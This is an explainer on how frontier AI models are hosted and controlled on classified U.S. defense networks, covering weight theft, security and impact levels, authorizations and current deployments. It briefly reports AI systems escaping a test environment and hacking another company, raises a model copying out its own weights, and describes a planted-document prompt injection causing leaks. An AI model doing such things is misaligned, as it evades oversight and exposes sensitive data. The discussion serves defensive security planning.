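# Access control for AI models on classified systems: clearances, access rosters, revocation and defense impact levels

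## What has to be protected, and from whom

Access control for AI models on classified systems is the set of rules and technical mechanisms that determine where on U.S. government networks a model may run, who may use or maintain it, and how officials and companies withdraw that permission. It combines the limits governments have long placed on who may read their secrets with the limits software companies have long placed on who may copy their products. Both apply to the same machines when a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, runs on a classified network of the Defense Department (officially also the Department of War since September 2025). The developer wants to protect its model and the government wants to protect its information, so each has to trust the other's staff to some extent.

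### Model weights and the machines around them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program combines the weights with a user's text to produce a reply. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the replies are good, and nearly everything the model has learned is in them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the U.S. policy research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since exceeded both figures. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, or the layout of its calculation, which the structure of the weights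 may reveal.

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. The developer's account checks, filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with them, but a thief can train them out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats theft of weights as a separate kind of harm because a stolen model is entirely outside the developer's control, whereas sabotage and misuse happen inside the developer's systems.

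The size of a model's weights file helps the defender a little. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a transfer that large takes time and stands out on a monitored network, though compression can shorten it. A valuable training technique, by contrast, can leak through an overheard phone call, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. But the person who overhears it still needs data, engineers and a great many chips to build anything with it, whereas a weights file can be used immediately.

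In this field, "infrastructure" means all the machinery needed to use the weights. Servers hold the weights in memory while the model answers, and storage holds the saved copy and the backups. Administrators run the system from management consoles, and whoever controls a console can often create accounts, attach a disk to another machine or switch off an alarm. Update channels regularly carry security patches and new versions of the model across the network's boundary, so they are also a possible path for an attack. Logs record who did what, and for a language model they may include the full text of questions and answers, which makes the log as sensitive as the most sensitive thing anyone typed. At its middle level of security, RAND also wants the developer to monitor the whole supply chain, even for the air conditioners.

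### Classified information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts national security information by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from its unauthorized disclosure. The label is Confidential for expected damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who applies the label must be able to identify or describe the damage.

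A personnel clearance is a decision that someone is eligible for information up to one of these levels. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means a work reason to see that information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies shipping in the Pacific is not entitled to see a file about a negotiation in Europe, even if that file is only Secret. The government puts some material in compartments, which are open only to people it has approved by name. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) deals with intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs protect matters such as particular weapons. The common abbreviation TS/SCI refers to Top Secret information that is also in an SCI compartment.

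Need to know is the hardest of these protections to maintain with a language model. An office can decide who sees the files in its own folders. But a model that can search the files of twenty offices may answer a question from another office with material its staff had no reason to see, even though everyone involved holds the right clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this hazard inside AI companies, where coding assistants and research tools with broad access might show restricted information to employees who lack authorization. A shared model on a Secret network poses the same problem, with more serious consequences.

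### Two owners

The weights belong to the developer and usually arrive unclassified. The executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and a company that trains a commercial model for itself ordinarily holds no such information. The prompts, the documents users feed in and the model's outputs belong to the government, and their classification depends on their content. But if an agency trains the model further on classified documents, the new weights may retain traces of them, and the same file may then contain both the developer's secrets and the government's.

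A developer can protect its model weights from commercial customers by not giving them a copy. According to an OpenAI blog post from October 2023, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. Outsiders used its most capable models through an API, which passes text back and forth while the weights stay where they are. An API that runs over the internet can't serve a network with no internet connection, so a copy of the weights has to go inside that network, onto machines the developer may not administer.

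When a developer's model runs on a classified government system, each owner's trusted people become the other's possible insider threats. The Pentagon may trust a system administrator with a TS/SCI clearance to see war plans, and her job gives her control of the disks that hold the model's weights. But the developer has never interviewed her, and it might not let one of its own employees in the same post copy that file. The developer's best engineer is trusted with the weights and will want to see the real prompts and outputs when the model misbehaves, but he may hold no clearance. Often a cloud provider is also involved, and its technicians can access both the weights and the government's data but answer fully to neither owner.

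The two fears can also lead to conflicting design requirements. A developer worried about theft wants detailed logs that its own security staff can read, because a strange pattern of queries may be the first sign of an attack. But the government considers those logs classified records, and sending them to the developer's offices would be the disclosure it is trying to prevent.

### Attackers and security levels

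The amount of protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. RAND divided attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The figures in the table are upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker class and matching level | Rough resources | Example | One measure the level adds |
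|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less | A disgruntled employee | A software interface to the weights that makes copying harder |
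| OC4, SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5, SL5 | A thousand specialists, years, $1 billion, state support | A leading cyber power's top-priority operation | A completely isolated network |

RAND is less certain about the protection its higher security levels provide. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, while a system at SL5 could only plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously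 hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with authorized access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

The SL5 measures include protection equivalent to what the government requires for TS/SCI, but putting a model on a Top Secret network does not by itself achieve SL5. Such a network provides isolation, guards and vetted staff that few companies could arrange for themselves. However, isolation does little about an administrator who is already inside, and the government designed its controls around its own documents. The deployment also creates another copy of the weights. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 routes to the weights and warns that strength against one route does not make up for a gap in another. Whether the deployment leaves the developer better or worse off depends on how the new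 site's security compares with that of the weakest place where the weights are already stored.

Several people who work on these questions doubt that companies can settle them alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do, and they ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, though those firms could hardly sell deterrence of foreign states.

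RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars, but those measures may be becoming outdated because an attacker can now be software. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI was investigating how its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. If models can do work that used to take a team of specialists, an attacker with an OC2 budget may be able to carry out an OC3 operation. Delaney and colleagues also count the model itself as a potential thief that might try to copy out its own weights.

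### The record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. In 2024, RAND had counted one permanent leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and thought a second leak arguably qualified. The two statements are compatible if "theft" means a break-in. The leaks were of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week they were circulating freely online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks could happen without a flaw in the company's own defenses, because other people already had the weights. A developer that sends a model to a government site takes a similar risk,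 though the recipients there face much heavier penalties.

Hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, they took details about the design of its technology but are not believed to have taken any algorithms or training data.

Several incidents from 2026 come close to weight theft, but none is a confirmed case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that in April a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day the company announced a limited release. They got in partly because one of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). They obtained use of the model, which Anthropic can cut off, rather than a copy of the weights, which they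 could have kept.

In September, U.S. agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale (IBTimes UK, *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing*, 2026). One way to do this without the weights file is distillation, in which a rival puts many questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Locking the room where the weights are stored does not prevent this. RAND includes distillation among its routes because the resulting model can mimic the original.

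In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden audio recorder. OpenAI staff had found it plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings there often dealt with unpublished research and the company's government business. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, but these might still be useful to a spy interested in the Pentagon's use of AI.

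The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that a model's weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and an owner has little reason to suspect a theft if the thief copies a file and uses it quietly. The cases that did become public matter for classified deployments because so many involved someone who already had access: a customer's employee, a contractor and, if the charge is proven, a staff engineer.

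Access control deals with such people by determining where the system may run, who is eligible to use it, who has permission now, and how that permission ends. The Defense Department's impact levels, which grade cloud services by the sensitivity of what they may hold, largely determine where the system may run. Eligibility depends mainly on background investigations and clearances. Because eligibility is broad and lasts for years, somebody also has to keep a current list of the people and software accounts with a reason to be on this particular system, and the machines have to enforce it. When a contractor changes jobs, they may still have a working key, an open session and a badge for the building, all of which have to be revoked.

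## How defense impact levels classify cloud systems

The Pentagon officially grades cloud services at four impact levels: 2, 4, 5 and 6. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, defines the levels in a guide for cloud providers and decides which services meet them. The levels apply to services, not people. A Secret clearance does not by itself give a contractor an account on a level 6 system.

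A language model that staff reach over a network counts as a cloud service. If one company offers a chatbot on a second company's servers in a third company's building, the rules bind all three, according to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The rules below come from Version 1, Release 2 of that guide, dated January 30, 2025. The current edition is Release 7, dated June 30, 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by a firm that sells compliance help to cloud providers, describes Release 7 as mostly a change to the rules on providers' staff and facilities, plus the removal of expired transition rules. The details on cleared facilities at level 6 are therefore the most likely to have changed.

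### The four levels

An impact level reflects the kind of information in the system and the harm that would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. The mission owner, the defense organization that uses the cloud service, rates its system on those points and picks the level that fits best. For sensitive unclassified work, the mission's authorizing official makes the final choice and is accountable for the risk.

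Each level has a baseline, a list of security controls the provider must have in place. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. The baselines start from FedRAMP, the government-wide program for checking cloud services, which has a Moderate list and a longer High list. The Pentagon adds controls from CNSSI 1253, an instruction by the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for military and intelligence systems. Some kinds of data, such as personal records, require further sets of controls called overlays.

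| Level | Data allowed | Control baseline | Network connection | Who may share the cloud | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate | Internet | Anyone, including the public | Whatever FedRAMP requires |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) and other unclassified mission data | FedRAMP Moderate plus CNSSI 1253 controls at moderate | Approved gateways for users on the Pentagon's unclassified network; private or internet links for others | Governments at all levels and their contractors; in some cases other companies | Strong virtual separation between customers |
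| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus CNSSI 1253 controls at high, with extra controls for national security systems | As at level 4 | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | Physical separation from non-federal customers; virtual separation among federal ones |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | As for national security systems at level 5, plus the overlay for classified information | SIPRNet or another approved circuit | Federal agencies, and contractors running Secret systems for them | Dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work |

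"Moderate" and "high" in the CNSSI 1253 entries refer to confidentiality and integrity. DISA does not specify availability, so a mission owner has to negotiate it in the contract. The impact level alone does not guarantee that a command post's AI assistant will be available overnight.

Level 2 adds few requirements for providers beyond those of civilian agencies. Any service that meets FedRAMP Moderate or High qualifies automatically, without a written decision from DISA, and the Pentagon's data may be stored alongside that of private companies. Level 2 covers public information and information that needs a modest safeguard, such as a username and password.

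Level 4 is the lowest level that can hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the government to safeguard. Earlier guidance gave export-controlled technical data and health records as examples. Level 4 also covers sensitive military data that is not formally CUI, including data that directly supports operations. The provider must keep the data under U.S. jurisdiction and show that customers sharing a machine cannot reach each other's files. It must also be able to give investigators another customer's data without giving them the Pentagon's.

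A service at level 4 or 5 has to keep working if the Pentagon disconnects from the internet during a conflict or a cyberattack, so an AI assistant cannot have a hidden dependence on a public web search or a developer's commercial API. The provider may use the Pentagon's data only as its contract specifies, so a developer cannot train its next model on military prompts unless the contract allows it.

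DISA describes the likely harm from a leak as "limited" at level 2 and "serious" at levels 4, 5 and 6, which differ in the type of information they cover. The choice between levels 4 and 5 is partly a matter of judgment, because an authorizing official may put ordinary CUI at level 5 if its owner wants more protection.

DISA's separation rules for level 5 in its 2025 guide are not entirely consistent. In one passage, DISA allows separation by software alone for all unclassified levels, but its specific rules for level 5 require physical separation from customers outside the federal government. DISA noted that it was reviewing the section with those specific rules. A provider planning a level 5 service would be wise to assume that physical separation is required.

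### Why there is no level 1 or 3

The numbering comes from an older scheme with six levels. Level 1 covered public information and level 3 covered the less sensitive kinds of CUI. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 to simplify the choice. DISA kept the remaining numbers to match earlier documents.

The 2015 rules also allow a system at a higher level to process data from a lower one, so an office that works on Secret reports can keep its public manuals in the same system. They forbid the reverse, so a single Secret paragraph in a level 4 system is a security incident, known as a spill.

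In 2015 DISA also lowered the baseline from high to moderate at every level, even for Secret information, because most of the systems it expected to move to commercial clouds were rated moderate. FedRAMP had no High baseline yet, and DISA planned to consider one once FedRAMP released it. The 2025 guide moved levels 5 and 6 to High and gave existing services until the end of that year to meet its updated controls. Older descriptions of these two levels can therefore understate the current requirements.

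### Why national security systems start at level 5

A national security system is one that the government uses for military command, intelligence, weapons or similar work, which excludes payroll systems. A system that plans troop movements qualifies even if every document on it is unclassified, because an enemy could disrupt an operation by altering or disabling it.

National policy sets FedRAMP High, plus the extra controls in CNSSI 1253, as the minimum for national security systems. Assessors test a level 4 service against a lower standard, so nobody has checked whether it meets those controls. The mission owner cannot add the missing safeguards alone, because many of them concern the provider's machines and staff. Level 5 is the lowest level at which DISA assesses these safeguards.

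An AI assistant can move into the stricter category without receiving any new kind of document. A tool that summarizes maintenance reports may be routine office software. If commanders start using it to decide which units can deploy, it may have become part of a national security system, and the authorizing official has to reconsider whether level 4 is enough.

### Why level 6 needs its own infrastructure

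Commercial clouds are cheap largely because many customers share each machine. Software called a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual ones and keeps the customers apart. DISA warns that an attacker could get around this separation by exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor or by going through the provider's management systems, which have privileged access to all customers' data. It also warns that a court might order the seizure of a disk that holds another customer's files along with the Pentagon's.

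At level 6, DISA reduces these risks by removing everyone except federal users from the infrastructure. The servers, the storage and the systems administrators use to run them must form a closed environment, in a building approved for classified work at that level or above. The management systems must be included because if a technician could restart a Secret server from the console that runs the provider's commercial cloud, a hacker who took over that console could do the same.

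Users reach the service through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information up to Secret, or through another circuit approved under national policy. An ordinary internet connection would expose the service to attackers anywhere and carry Secret prompts and answers across equipment the government doesn't control.

DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud, but it does not count the copy as commercially available. Only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer such a copy. Agencies can share it. For example, an Army office and a civilian department could use the same servers, with software keeping their data apart. That separation doesn't determine who within an agency has a need to know, so a shared AI assistant still requires its own controls over who can search what.

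### Above Secret, and the informal level 7

The official scale stops at Secret. For work above that level, DISA refers readers to other policies and notes that U.S. intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services. The 2025 guide has no level 7, so it has no baseline, separation rule or provisional authorization for one. InfusionPoints' account of the 2026 edition covers only levels 4, 5 and 6.

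When the Pentagon announced agreements with AI companies in May 2026, it referred to "Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments" alongside level 6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) described level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The label is useful shorthand, but it can suggest that DISA has tested a service against a published standard one step above level 6. A buyer can learn more about an "IL7" product by asking which official accepted the risk, for which system and for what classification.

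The main computer security rule for systems that handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is Intelligence Community Directive 503, signed in 2008 by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *ICD 503*, the head of each agency may appoint authorizing officials, who "explicitly accept a defined level of risk" for a particular system and environment, so the risk decision belongs to the agency. According to Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503*, the directive allows the intelligence community to adopt standards from the same two bodies that supply the Pentagon's controls. The technical requirements can therefore be similar to the Pentagon's, even though the rules are separate.

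Intelligence Community Directive 705 requires agencies to handle SCI inside accredited facilities, known as SCIFs, which must follow rules for walls, doors, alarms and visitors. Servers that hold compartmented reports must be in a SCIF, and so must the screens on which analysts read them. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, also includes a directive on artificial intelligence, number 505.

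A Top Secret defense system that holds no compartmented material still needs an official's authorization under the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's general process. For a Defense Intelligence Agency assistant that searches SCI reports, an official would accept the risk under directive 503, and the servers would be in a facility accredited under directive 705. A DISA authorization at level 6 for the same software might provide useful evidence, but it could not replace the risk acceptance or the facility accreditation.

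### How a service gets permission to operate

A cloud offering needs two approvals from different officials. DISA grants a provisional authorization when it finds the offering secure enough for a given impact level. The mission owner's authorizing official grants an authority to operate, accepting the risk of using the offering for a particular job. The approvals are separate because DISA cannot know what every office will do with a service, and few offices could inspect a cloud provider's data centers.

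A company that wants authorization at impact level 4, 5 or 6 needs a part of the Defense Department to sponsor it. The sponsor applies through a DISA website and helps check the evidence. A startup therefore can't begin the process without an interested defense customer, even if its product is good.

An independent firm with FedRAMP accreditation tests the service against the baseline. Companies can reuse much of an existing FedRAMP assessment and add the Pentagon's extra controls, which saves them from paying for the same tests twice. DISA warns its assessors to look carefully if another federal agency has already approved the service, since that agency may have accepted risks that the Pentagon should not. A service that passes at its highest intended level is automatically approved for the lower levels.

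**Provisional authorization.** DISA's assessors review the outside firm's report and write an overall judgment of the risk. DISA's authorizing official then grants or refuses the provisional authorization, which covers one offering, not the whole company. For example, a cloud provider's level 5 approval for data storage doesn't cover its new AI service.

An application built on another organization's approved cloud inherits that cloud's safeguards but still needs its own authorization. A private copy of the cloud installed on a military base needs a new assessment because the hardware and location have changed. The earlier authorization informs that assessment but does not replace it.

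Under section 239.7602-1 of the Pentagon's procurement rules, contracting officers may normally buy cloud services only from a provider that already has DISA's authorization at the right level. The Pentagon's chief information officer can waive this requirement. A private service run from U.S. government premises may obtain its authorization after the contract award, but must do so before anyone uses it for real work.

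At level 6, the order of these steps makes it hard for new providers to enter. The provider's building needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The provider can't get that clearance without a contract that calls for classified work, and it normally can't win the cloud contract without the authorization that depends on the clearance. DISA acknowledges that authorization before award is impossible unless the company already has a suitable service in a cleared facility through other contracts. Although the exceptions help, the rule favors firms that already do classified work. InfusionPoints advises companies to start on facility clearances early because they can't control sponsorship or government processing.

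**Authority to operate.** To build its case, the mission owner then prepares a business analysis, chooses an offering with the right provisional authorization and agrees in writing which party handles which security task, as DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) requires. If the mission owner rents bare computing infrastructure, it secures the operating system, the applications and everything else it installs. If it rents finished software, the provider does most of that work and the mission owner mainly controls accounts and rules of use.

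Some of the mission owner's tasks are small and easy to get wrong, such as limiting privileges on the provider's customer portal. A later DISA document, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), requires portal credentials to carry only the privileges their holders need, and rates a failure to do so as high severity. If a customer gives too many people full privileges, its data can be lost even when the provider runs its cloud well.

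The mission's authorizing official reviews all this evidence, including the weaknesses DISA found, and may ask for extra safeguards before signing the authority to operate, which the mission needs even at level 2. If the official belongs to one military service, the approval normally covers only that service's use.

### Changes, monitoring and revocation

An authorization depends on the provider keeping the service in the condition that assessors approved. The provider scans for vulnerabilities every month and has an independent assessor reassess the service every year. The Department of War has also announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

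Before a significant change, the provider must give the Pentagon 30 days' notice. A change is significant if it is likely to affect the system's security, for example by extending the service beyond the boundary that DISA assessed. DISA warns the mission owners who use the service, and reviewers examine the planned change. After the change, an independent assessor retests the affected service. A planned sale of the company requires six months' notice, which gives mission owners time to retrieve their data if the new owner is unacceptable.

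DISA's authorizing official can revoke a provisional authorization if the provider makes a risky change without approval, loses its FedRAMP authorization or stops meeting its security duties. If a cloud loses its authorization, a chatbot that runs on it may lose its own, even if the chatbot's maker did nothing wrong.

DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and promises to work with the provider on the problem first. Its caution is understandable, since every mission using the service depends on the approval. But that dependence also weakens the threat of revocation, because the more offices rely on a single AI service, the harder it becomes for DISA to withdraw its approval. Revocation also applies to a whole service, so removing one dismissed contractor from a system takes different tools.

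### What an authorization certifies about an AI model

DISA's assessors examine a service and how its provider runs it, including where the servers are, how the provider separates customers, who has access, how it detects intrusions and how it handles updates. They do not certify that a model gives correct answers, resists manipulation or follows its instructions. A level 6 authorization permits a model to receive Secret reports, but the model may still summarize them badly.

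The Defense Department added guidance for this gap in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure needs an authority to operate. The model doesn't need its own, but it must go through a lighter process called Assess Only, which the department uses for components that run inside a larger authorized system.

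Assess Only produces a file of evidence about the model's origin, training, software components, vulnerability scan results and performance in security tests. The team adds this file to the infrastructure's authorization package so that the official who signs can review the model and the infrastructure together. If tests find serious weaknesses that the team cannot fix, the official can refuse authorization or accept the weaknesses in a written plan with a justification.

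The guide explicitly relieves authorizing officials of responsibility for the model's performance, though performance results should inform their decisions. Accuracy and suitability fall mainly under the Pentagon's testing rules and its Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance from its chief AI office. On paper, this division is reasonable, because a cybersecurity official is poorly placed to judge whether a model is accurate about artillery.

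In practice the two questions overlap. If someone plants a document in an assistant's files with a hidden instruction to reveal other files, and the model follows it, the model's behavior causes a leak. The Pentagon's guide lists adversarial manipulation of data as a threat to AI systems in use, but it says no single standard determines how much security evidence is enough, so two officials could reasonably accept the same model based on quite different tests.

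Adding a model to a system that already has an authority to operate typically does not require a new authorization. The team scans and assesses the model, and the authorizing official decides whether the risk has changed enough to require one. This makes it much easier to keep models up to date, but it relies heavily on the official's judgment, because a more capable model may be able to do things with the same files and permissions that its predecessor could not. If the replacement is a significant change to the service, a cloud provider that hosts the model may separately have to give DISA 30 days' notice.

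The document is guidance, and parts of the department may adapt it to their needs. The Pentagon's chief information officer still listed it among current policies and guides in July 2026. Under the guidance, SCI work follows the separate intelligence and defense policies.

Impact levels also leave out most of what the developer cares about, because they are based on the government's information and not the value of the model's weights. The same weights could be in a level 2 service and a level 6 service, with very different protection, even though a thief would gain the same thing from either. Many of the controls that keep intruders away from military files also protect the weights, and teams following the tailoring guide have to account for weights when they dispose of a system. But DISA grants provisional authorization based on its judgment of risk to the Pentagon, so a developer that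 wants to know whether its model is safe from the site's own administrators has to assess that itself.

### Moving one assistant from public data to Secret reports

Suppose an Army maintenance office wants an assistant that answers questions about vehicles. At first the assistant uses only manuals that the Army has already published. The office can choose a commercial service with FedRAMP Moderate approval without written authorization from DISA, reach it over the internet and share it with private companies. The office's authorizing official still has to approve the use, and the authorization package has to include the evidence about the model.

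A few months later, the office wants to add repair records that count as CUI. Every part of the assistant that handles the records, including the service that runs the model, then has to be in an offering with a level 4 authorization. Moving the records into an approved storage service is not enough, because an assistant of this kind typically copies passages from its documents into a search index, sends them to the model with each question and may keep them in its logs.

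If the chosen AI service has only level 2 approval, the office must find another service or sponsor this one through an assessment. Users now connect through the Pentagon's gateways, and the data must stay under U.S. jurisdiction. If the records name injured soldiers, privacy rules may add controls. The authorizing official reviews the new arrangement and decides whether to accept the new risk.

The office should also look at what the assistant produces, because a summary of every broken truck in a brigade could show an enemy that the brigade can't move, even if the repair record for one truck reveals little. The Pentagon's tailoring guide recommends that teams review an AI system's outputs, at least whenever it comes up for reauthorization, to check whether the system now belongs in a higher category. If commanders use the summaries to plan operations, the assistant may have become part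 of a national security system. It would then need a level 5 service, with the High baseline and no commercial customers on the same hardware.

Next, the office asks to include Secret reports on how vehicles fail under enemy fire. No setting on the existing service can make this lawful, so the office needs a second copy of the assistant on level 6 infrastructure, with the model, the search index and the logs all inside the Secret environment. The building needs a facility clearance, the provider's staff need clearances, and users need access to SIPRNet. The new site needs its own provisional authorization unless it is part of an offering that already has one. The office's official also has to sign a new authority to operate.

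The old assistant can go on answering unclassified questions. The office can copy its manuals and repair records to the Secret side so that staff there can search everything in one place, but nothing may move back automatically. An answer that draws on a Secret report may itself be Secret even if it never quotes the report, and an authorized person has to review it before it goes onto an unclassified network. If the office trains the model further on the Secret reports, the new weights have to stay on the Secret side.

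Adding compartmented intelligence about the enemy's weapons would put the assistant outside DISA's impact levels. The office would need a third copy in an accredited facility, and an authorizing official acting under the intelligence community's rules would have to approve it.

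## Where frontier models run on classified networks, and how they get there

The Pentagon's main portal for commercial AI models, GenAI.mil, is an unclassified service at impact level 5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government, from the model family xAI developed, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Staff may enter controlled unclassified information into all three. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

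The Pentagon wants to extend the portal to Secret and above. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office that runs the portal, described plans for versions at impact levels 6 and 7 and said he expected more models to arrive within a few months. The models that arrived in August were at level 5.

### Agreements, authorizations and daily use

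News about AI on classified networks tends to conflate three events: a company signs a supply agreement, officials authorize a particular service to hold information at a particular level, and people with accounts begin using a model for their work. Months can pass between these events, even on unclassified networks. The Pentagon announced in December 2025, in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, that Grok would "soon" join GenAI.mil, and staff got it eight months later.

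In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for impact levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear whether all eight had full authorization. That account fits the evidence better than Breaking Defense's description of the companies' AI as "now approved" for both levels. The Pentagon wrote only that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" and named no authorized product. Its spokesperson also told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalizing contract details.

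Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, divided the eight companies into makers of proprietary models, open-source suppliers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A cloud company can fulfill its agreement by hosting another company's model. The table gives the public evidence for each company as of late 2026. It also includes Anthropic because its Claude models were on classified systems before the agreements.

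| Company | Main contribution | Authorization for Secret or above | Evidence of classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and related models | Signed a classified contract; has not named the host cloud in its account of the deal | Michael reports that Maven users have tried newer versions; o3 ran at Los Alamos |
| Google | Gemini and an air-gapped cloud | Level 6, with Gemini in scope; Top Secret for the cloud | No confirmed daily use |
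| SpaceX | Grok | No published authorization for the model | Michael reports that Maven users have tried it |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Cloud infrastructure | Both ran clouds for Secret data before the agreements | Nothing public tied to the agreements |
| Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | Agreement only | Nothing public tied to the agreement |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | Open-weight models, and chips from NVIDIA | Agreements only | None |
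| Anthropic | Claude | Reached classified systems through the software company Palantir | In use until the Pentagon began removing it in 2026 |

There is little evidence of daily use. Maven is a Palantir system that the military uses for command, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Michael told reporters in September that Maven users who had "seen" newer versions of ChatGPT preferred them to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He was defending the decision to drop Anthropic and gave no user numbers, and those users may have seen the models only in trials. But he also said that all of the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, so models other than Claude were presumably doing that work.

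Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a lawsuit. They cover agreements from July 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that became the basis of AI tools on classified networks. OpenAI's is the only released contract that covers a classified deployment. Outsiders therefore know more about OpenAI's arrangement than about its competitors', but this difference may have little to do with how far each company has progressed.

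The Pentagon has since become less open about who is responsible for these systems. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversaw GenAI.mil and Maven, is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its website lists only its two most senior officials. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven program (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

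### A model in a provider's classified cloud

The simplest way to bring a commercial model to a classified network is to host its weights on a cloud provider's servers inside the network and offer access through a copy of the commercial API.

OpenAI described one such deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The deployment is "cloud-only," so OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack around the model, including classifiers that it can update. These are smaller programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers also take part.

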